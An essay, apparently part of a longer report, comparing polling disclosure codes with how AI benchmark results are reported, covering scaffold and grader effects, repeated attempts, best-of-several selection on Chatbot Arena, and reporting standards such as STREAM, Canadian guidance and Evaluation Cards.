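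Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that this effect was probably hiding about 2 points of Democratic support in a typical national poll, or about 1 point by a more cautious calculation. They correctly predicted the direction of the error but may have missed its main cause. Morris later attributed most of the error to likely-voter models, especially those that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the expected result of 14. This apparently reversed the pattern of 2024, when AAPOR's task force found that firms relying on people's own word did worse than those using voting records.

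Publishing the recalled-vote figures had exposed a probable error, but the polls still missed. Firms had a reason to keep their weights, because they had underestimated Trump in three presidential elections and didn't want to overlook Republicans again. Disclosure codes don't require firms to change methods that outsiders have criticised.

Pollsters could also show readers the size of errors they can't yet explain. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters use past elections to calculate how far polls typically miss, and include this in the published margin of error. For a poll of 800 people, that would widen the usual margin from ±3.5 points to about ±7.

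Even the warning about recalled votes depended on details that many firms did not disclose. Firms published how respondents said they had voted in 2024 for only about half of the polls from September and October 2026. AAPOR's code requires a firm to disclose that it weighted by past vote, but not how many Trump and Harris voters were in its sample.

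## How much do AI scores depend on choices the headline leaves out?

The margin of error beside an AI score, if there is one, usually reflects only the choice of items or random variation between repeated runs. Messing recalculated it to include the choice of grader, prompt wording and other settings. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53–70% smaller than the recalculated one. A published margin of ±3 points should therefore have been about ±6 to ±10.

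The safety application was the AILuminate test with three AI graders. Messing also varied the wording of the graders' instructions and repeated the judgments. The graders rated 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mainly about the borderline cases. Averaging over three graders and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%. (MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary.)

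A larger test can make a score look much more certain than it is. When Messing used one AI grader with one prompt to judge matches between chatbots, the usual 95% interval worked reasonably well for 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, the interval contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

The rule for handling unreadable answers can affect results far more than the wording of a sensible prompt. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, four versions of the prompt gave similar scores, between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth version, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter and so produced many responses that broke off early. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

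### Developers against independent testers

If developers' choices raised their own models' scores, independent testers should get lower ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, checked this on GPQA-Diamond for one leading model from each of eight developers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, compares developers' scores with independent ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs.

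| Test | Model | Developer's score (%) | Independent score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| | Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| | Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| | Mistral Large | 48.6 (another tester's score, endorsed by Mistral) | 51.3 | −2.7 |
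| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 77.6 | +3.3 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 74.2 | +2.0 |
| | GPT-5 variants | 80.0 | 72.8 | +7.2 |

None of the GPQA differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on this test. However, Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Epoch would not have noticed if developers routinely added one or two points. The average gap was 0.7 points in the developers' favour, which could easily be chance.

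GPQA-Diamond also leaves an evaluator few decisions, because the questions and their four answer choices are fixed. In a separate article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported trying several prompts and randomness settings on an open model from OpenAI. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, Epoch couldn't distinguish these differences from chance either.

The gaps on SWE-bench Verified are larger. The survey attributes the 2- to 4-point advantage for Claude and Gemini to decisions about the scaffold, such as how it prompts the model, how it picks among candidate solutions and how much computing power it uses. The GPT-5 scores are harder to compare because the versions and settings differed. OpenAI has since stopped reporting this test because some of its problems and solutions were in models' training data. That makes the scores a poor guide to ability, but it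 should inflate both the developer's score and the independent one, so it probably doesn't explain the gaps.

Some developers' scores also cover only part of the test. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. Pollsters face the same uncertainty about people who don't respond, though on a much larger scale.

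### Different scaffolds and different computers

Epoch reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. One reason is that a scaffold can change how a model approaches a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. With another scaffold, CORE-Agent, those shares were 21% and 31%. CORE-Agent was less accurate, largely because fallback methods such as looking at a figure kept failing.

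Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data, making it one of the more careful comparisons. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as finding facts online and combining them with information from a file. Starace gave 139 of these tasks to five models under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each task. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

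The 14-point gap counts Opus attempts stopped by a software defect as failures. Excluding them doubles the gap to 28 points, so the choice of how to count crashed runs mattered as much as the choice of scaffold. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold, but Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks. Contrary to the original plan, the simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gap.

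Smaller comparisons need more caution. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and chance variation in a single run was about two tasks.

A scaffold can raise or lower every score without changing which model comes first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench but 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. Even so, if scaffolds barely affect the ranking on one test, readers can't assume the same of another.

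Many leaderboards leave out this uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, published margins of error that covered only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs by 17 models under six scaffolds. The published margins overlapped for 12 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and the way scaffolds suit some models better than others, the margins overlapped for all 16.

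The computer running the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times, changing only the available memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher without limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra capacity mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the model could use memory-intensive approaches and solved more tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

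Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0. Those limits remove only one source of variation. According to Epoch, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench depending on which programming interface connected its model to the test.

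### One grader against another

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with people who maintain the software. The grader runs a set of tests on a model's fix and accepts the fix if it passes. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 fixes by AI models and decide whether they would accept each one, without telling them who had written it.

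Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. With this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without it. The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer normally would, so METR did not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable fixes.

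Part of this gap exists because the graders were measuring different things. A fix can pass every test and still be too untidy for a project to adopt. Readers who take the automated score as the share of real problems the model would resolve are likely to overestimate the model, even if the developer quotes the score correctly.

Graders that follow an answer key can be wrong too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from 15 older tests, inspecting every one that at least one leading model had apparently got wrong. For most of the tests, more than half of the apparent failures were due to errors in the questions or answer key. The tests were already easy for these early-2025 models, so the proportion is probably lower on harder tests, where models make more real mistakes.

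### House effects that vary by model

An evaluator's usual scaffold, prompt, grader and hardware can each produce what pollsters call a house effect, a consistent difference between one organization's results and those of others. Random variation between runs is not a house effect, and neither are errors in an answer key that all evaluators share.

Evaluators' house effects can change over time, as pollsters' can. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits (which cap how much text a model can process) for SWE-bench Verified, and the same models then scored significantly higher. The change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page records the upgrade as version 2.0, and the main graph no longer shows earlier results by default. Without that record, a reader comparing a January score with a March score could have mistaken the upgrade's effect for progress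 in AI.

Polling analysts usually treat a firm's house effect as a fixed number of points that they can subtract. Starace's results suggest that a fixed correction will often fail for AI agents. A laboratory that used the worst of the three scaffolds would have understated Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points on the harder tasks and GPT-5.5's by 6. Correcting both scores by the average would raise Opus 4.7's too little and GPT-5.5's too much.

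Sometimes only the developer knows whether a gap is a house effect or selective reporting. If a company uses its own scaffold for every model and publishes whatever score it gets, the gap is a house effect. If it tries five scaffolds on each new model and publishes the highest score without mentioning the other four, the gap is selective reporting. The published score and scaffold description could be identical in both cases, so readers would need to know how many scaffolds the company tried.

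### Why repeated attempts raise a score

A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt scores about 83% under pass@5 because its chance of failing five times in a row is only 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. In general,

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts.

This formula applies to one item at a time, and a model's average score doesn't show how its chance of success varies between items. The three imaginary models below all score 30% with one attempt.

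| Chance of solving each item on one attempt | Score with one attempt | Score if any of five attempts may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every item | 30% | 83% |
| 10% for half the items, 50% for the other half | 30% | 69% |
| 100% for three items in ten, zero for the rest | 30% | 30% |

Extra attempts greatly raise the first model's score but not the third's, so they could reverse a ranking. A model that always solves the same 40% of items beats the first model when each gets one attempt but scores far below it when each gets five.

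NIST found a real example of such a contrast in its statistical analysis of benchmark results. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But when the models answered the same question repeatedly, their results were more consistent on the tables than on the arguments. Additional attempts should therefore raise the score more on the arguments. NIST could detect the difference in consistency only because it had the result of each attempt at each question.

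A laboratory that always allows five attempts produces a house effect, but one that picks the number after seeing which makes its model look best is reporting selectively. Both should state the number of attempts.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer who publishes only the highest of several versions' scores gains from luck, like a campaign that releases only its best poll. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the average inflation is

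$$\text{expected inflation} = c_N \times \text{standard error}$$

where *c<sub>N</sub>* is the average value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions it is 1.54. A model that gets half of 200 items right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of ten such versions will land about 5.4 points too high on average. With two versions the inflation is 2.0 points, and with 27 it is 7.0.

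In practice, all ten versions usually take the same test, so their errors are partly shared. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the highest score also helps find the best one. Retesting the top scorer on new items would remove the inflation and keep any real improvement.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their matches. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that developers could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers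 found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

To test how much submitting multiple versions of a model could help a developer, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

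LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the gain was stronger. Singh and colleagues had used simulations to estimate a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrank as new votes arrived.

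Messing's calculations support LMArena on this point. Publishing the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 10 points if each had 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the leaderboard. An 11-point lead implies winning only 51.6% of matches, though an unearned lead of that size might still move a model up a few places in a crowded ranking. The inflation would be about 41 points if one AI grader with one prompt replaced the human voters, because collecting more matches would not remove that grader's quirks.

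These estimates cover only luck, but developers can also use private tests to find or build a version that appeals to the leaderboard's voters but differs from the one they release. In April 2025, the platform said Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

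Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. The platform, since renamed Arena, has changed its rules but adopted neither proposal. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If they later release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its general release must also confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical.

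The new votes should remove most of the luck from the winner's score, and the written confirmation addresses the problem seen with Llama 4. But readers still don't learn how many versions a developer tried or how the others scored, so developers can still report selectively without breaking the rules.

### How many problems did the model attempt?

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

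Mathematicians can use 234 solutions however many other problems the model failed to solve, so these percentages don't diminish the achievement. But a mathematician deciding whether to give the model another problem needs to know how often it succeeds. The 372 successes alone don't show this, since a model could reach that number whether it nearly always succeeds or hardly ever does.

The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues noted that an earlier announcement had implied a rate of 45%. A reader can't interpret the difference without knowing how the two sets of problems compared in difficulty and whether OpenAI counted partial progress the same way for both.

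OpenAI also gave some details about elicitation. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the 9% is less likely to reflect hundreds of attempts at each problem. However, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, left out the number of problems attempted. It presented ten results and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to be the cost of each. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Publishing only the successes is selective reporting if there were failures, but the announcement doesn't show whether there were any. If OpenAI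 had succeeded on 9% of its attempts, and each failure had cost as much as a success, the total cost would have been about $22,000 per solution.

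## What do AI developers disclose now, and what do reporting standards ask?

Model reports have grown very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined 22 reports and found that the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading each. Some reports gave dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. Developers often chose different tests, and even when two ran the same test, they could differ in which tasks they included, which scaffold they used and how much reasoning they allowed. As a result, someone can read two reports and still not know which model did better on a test that appears in both.

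In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" for recording a model's basic properties, test results and risks. According to McCaslin and colleagues, model cards have become the most widely adopted format for reporting on models, but developers never agreed on which details of a test to include. Three recent efforts address this. STREAM is a marking scheme for individual reports, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has published general principles, and Evaluation Cards use software to collect what developers and others have already published.

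### How STREAM grades a report

McCaslin, an independent researcher, published STREAM in August 2025 with seven co-authors from METR, Stanford, the research organisation GovAI and SecureBio, which designs tests of biological knowledge. They expanded an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

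STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the model report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the items, who wrote the answer key, and how people or an AI model graded the answers |
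| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, likely near-term improvement, the time allowed for reviewing results, and any disagreements |

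A reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. To earn half a point, every report must meet a stated minimum, such as giving the number of items the model answered. If those items came from a longer test, a full point also requires the number of items in the full test and an explanation of how the developer chose the subset.

A developer that uses an AI grader meets the minimum by saying whether anyone checked the grader's judgments against those of human experts or another AI grader. It earns the full point by also reporting the level of agreement or, if no one made the check, briefly explaining why. AAPOR's code similarly requires a polling firm that did not weight its data to say so.

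No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only to human graders and three only to AI graders. Another three apply if there is a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same test, and two if there isn't. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full points throughout.

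The details must appear in the model report. A developer that uses a public test gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the test's original paper. AAPOR likewise expects pollsters not to make readers search through several sources.

STREAM also asks for results under different test conditions, or a statement that the developer didn't try any. In its made-up example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It scores 63.7% when it also has higher computing limits and is graded on the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first figure would underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routinely publishing such comparisons will make it harder for developers to pick the most convenient result.

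Safeguards are among the test conditions that matter most. Under STREAM, developers should report which safeguards were active during each test and whether anyone tried to bypass them. In one OpenAI report, a model did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without them, although removing safeguards might be expected to raise scores on dangerous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing requests may also damage its abilities, in which case tests of the version without safeguards would understate the danger. They advise developers to test both versions.

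### What counts as uncertainty, and what to withhold

The Canadian guidance applies to AI evaluations of every kind. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department, belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It names no outside experts whom the institute consulted, but it builds on the Network's guidance and NIST's draft. It sets out five minimum disclosures:

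- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it is meant to inform;
- the method, including how the evaluator graded the answers;
- the model or system tested and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

There is no scoring system, and the amount of detail should depend on how risky the AI system is. Under the last item, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the company that developed or deployed the model, so that readers can decide whether they also want an independent test. This resembles AAPOR's rule on naming a poll's sponsor.

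The guidance is more specific than STREAM about error bars. It recommends a confidence interval for almost all evaluations, defined as the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% from another model is weak evidence that the other model is better.

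STREAM lets evaluators choose their own measure of uncertainty, and its sample answer appears to use a different one. The imaginary model in that answer averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and multiplying by 1.96 gives ±5.1 points, which nearly matches the published interval. The interval therefore seems to show only how much the score varies when the model takes the same test again. Another of STREAM's examples describes a test of 48 questions. If each were scored right or wrong, the choice of questions could add a margin of up to about ±14 points. Two developers could each follow one of the two documents and publish error bars that readers can't compare.

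Both documents allow evaluators to keep some details secret. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of any weaknesses in order to fix them. Evaluators should not publish questions that contain dangerous information or methods for defeating safeguards. They should also withhold a large share of their test questions, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or not.

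Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for omitting details from its model report if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that party's attestation that it has seen them. ISED describes who might receive secret material but does not ask those recipients to confirm anything publicly.

### Cards that software fills in

A long checklist may not be widely used if busy staff have to complete it by hand. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, tried to avoid this problem by building a system that assembles most of each record automatically from databases of test results, descriptions of benchmarks and facts about models. The researchers, who belong to an AI evaluation group called the EvalEval Coalition, based their list of details on 52 papers, chosen from 748 candidates, and on interviews with 10 or 12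 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (the paper gives both numbers).

The system traces each headline score to what the evaluator measured. For instance, one source lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The Evaluation Card shows that this is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scores on other parts or versions get separate records, so readers are less likely to compare them by mistake.

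Each record then shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how much has been published about the benchmark, whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and, if several sources reported one, whether their results and set-ups match. Readers can choose a technical version or a plain-language one, which replaces a list of missing settings with a statement that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

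Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no grades and set no pass mark. Readers can see the gaps in a card and have to decide whether they matter.

There is little evidence that developers have adopted any of these standards. No leading developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, and the Canadian guidance is voluntary, though some governments have begun to legally require other safety disclosures. Evaluation Cards already cover 5,816 models, but this doesn't show adoption because the system can create a card without the developer's help. EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* invites companies to submit results through their own accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and receive a "verified" mark. The number of companies that have done so would be a better measure of adoption.

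### Three model reports checked against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the grades show what developers disclosed without it. All three graders had helped write STREAM. Two of them graded most tests independently, all three resolved disagreements together, and each company had a chance to object before the grades were final.

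For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned full marks on at least one test. For another 8, the best result was half marks, and for the remaining 7, no report met the minimum. These figures take the best result on each criterion across all the reports, and every individual test did worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions in the same report. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

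Some of the clearest findings concern details that one company published and another left out.

| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval on a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion about risk | No | No | No |

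In the first two rows, at least one competitor had published these details, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. All three companies used some version of the virology test, but none of their reports gave both an error bar and a human comparison.

The missing human scores made Google DeepMind's results hard to interpret. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new one was somewhat better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was close enough that the difference could have been chance. (On the virology test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flattered the model.)

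In OpenAI's report, the choice of format may have hidden an improvement. On a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI wrote its report before SecureBio published that recommendation, and it did say which format it had used. But readers had no warning that the easier format might not show a difference between the two models. OpenAI was clearer about the laboratory test, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

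Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning, and they couldn't look the questions up because the test was private. The test was also small, and a score of 50% on 33 right-or-wrong questions has a margin of error of about ±17 points.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have omitted examples and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons. That probably explains some of the gaps, but OpenAI published partly redacted questions in 2024, so a company can give readers an idea of a dangerous test without revealing its contents.

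The comparison covers only three reports, which Reed and colleagues chose partly because they were unusually detailed. Other companies had published less or nothing. The results are also more than a year old, and reports seemed to be getting more detailed even then. Campsie and colleagues collected more recent reports, including the first extensive one for a Grok model, but nobody has graded that collection against STREAM.

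### Broader audits

Ghosh and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to examine about 102,000 published results. These covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, of which 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, they looked for only two settings, the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answer is. For AI agents, they also looked for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent, and the plan and limits were missing every time.

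Developers disclosed fewer basic settings than independent testers did. The researchers found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results. On average, the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

Those figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what developers published. Much of the data comes from leaderboards, volunteers and programs that convert the output of testing software. A blank field could mean that a developer withheld a setting, or that nobody copied it from a long system card. Testing software may also record settings automatically, which would make independent testers appear to disclose more if their results came straight from it. Still, someone who relies on leaderboards will rarely see enough detail to repeat a test.

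Independent checks were also scarce, with only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs having results from more than one party. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where the researchers could compare several organisations' results on the same measure. This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the threshold doesn't account for chance, and the same model can easily get scores that far apart on two 200-item tests.

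The best-known audit of AI companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than evaluations, ranging from the sources of training data to water use and whistleblower protection. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

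The fall in average scores only partly reflects companies disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time. Only 30% of the companies they contacted supplied a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some companies did stop publishing facts they had disclosed before, but the averages don't show how much of the decline this explains.

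The Index found that most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and STREAM does not ask for a measure of this overlap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy.

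Academics also leave out details, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain the omissions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged text written by AI. They looked for 20 details, such as the number of judges, and gave credit for any information, however vague. Only around half the papers included the judges' guidelines or explained why the researchers chose the qualities they measured. Very few reported statistical confidence or calculated how many judgments they needed. Many conferences already require researchers to complete checklists, but reviewers rarely check the answers.

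### AAPOR's list beside the AI standards

The table below compares AAPOR's list with STREAM's criteria and the Canadian minimum. It leaves out Evaluation Cards, which accept records with any number of gaps.

| Found in | Detail | Polling (AAPOR) | AI (STREAM or Canadian guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Questions or items | Exact wording of the questions behind reported results | One example item and answer (STREAM); a description of the item set (Canada) |
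| | Number of cases | People interviewed | Items used, and how the developer chose them if it left some out (STREAM) |
| | Uncertainty | Sampling error, where it applies | Any suitable measure, with the number of runs (STREAM); a confidence interval (Canada) |
| | Grading | Number of coders and any measure of their agreement; name and settings of any software | Who or what graded the answers, and how (both); level of agreement (STREAM) |
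| | Interests | Sponsor, researcher and original funder | The developer's part in creating the test (STREAM); the evaluator's ties to the developer (Canada) |
| | Limitations | A general statement | Limits of the particular test (both) |
| Polling only | Sampling frame | The source of the sample and how much of the population it covers | |
| | Population weights | Each step, the variables and the source of the targets | |
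| | Dates | When data collection took place | |
| AI only | Purpose | | The threat or use that the test is meant to inform (both) |
| | Model tested | | Version (both) and active safeguards (STREAM) |
| | Elicitation | | Prompts and settings (both); scaffold, tools and computing limits (STREAM) |
| | Comparison point | | Human scores, or a substitute (STREAM) |
| | Reaching a conclusion | | What would have changed it, who disagreed and how long the review lasted (STREAM) |
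| | Attestation | | An independent party's statement about details withheld from the public (STREAM) |

Polling codes and AI reporting standards can cover the same topic but differ greatly in how much they require. A pollster has to publish every question behind a reported result, whereas a developer can satisfy STREAM with one example from a test of several hundred items. STREAM is stricter about limitations, since a developer seeking full marks must explain where a particular test differs from the real danger.

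Neither AAPOR nor STREAM requires a result for each subgroup or type of task. STREAM does call for results by test condition, so a reader might learn how a model performed with and without web search, but not how its scores on virology and chemistry differed.

The AI standards also leave as much room for selective reporting as AAPOR's code does, because they don't require developers to list every test they ran. To earn full marks under STREAM, a report must describe any important evidence for its conclusion that came from outside the published tests. But the developer decides which evidence is important, so a developer that ran five biology tests and published three could call the other two unimportant and not mention them.

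## Where does the comparison between polls and AI evaluations fail?

A polling rule is worth copying only if the reason behind it also applies to AI evaluations. For example, AAPOR makes pollsters publish the exact wording of their questions because this helps readers and harms almost nobody. But publishing the questions in an AI test can ruin the test. Some other differences between polls and AI evaluations strengthen the case for disclosure.

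### Few events check an AI score

Election results show how wrong the final polls were. AI scores seldom face a comparable check, though Epoch AI has tried to create one from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and seeing how well AI models do them. In the October round, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get.

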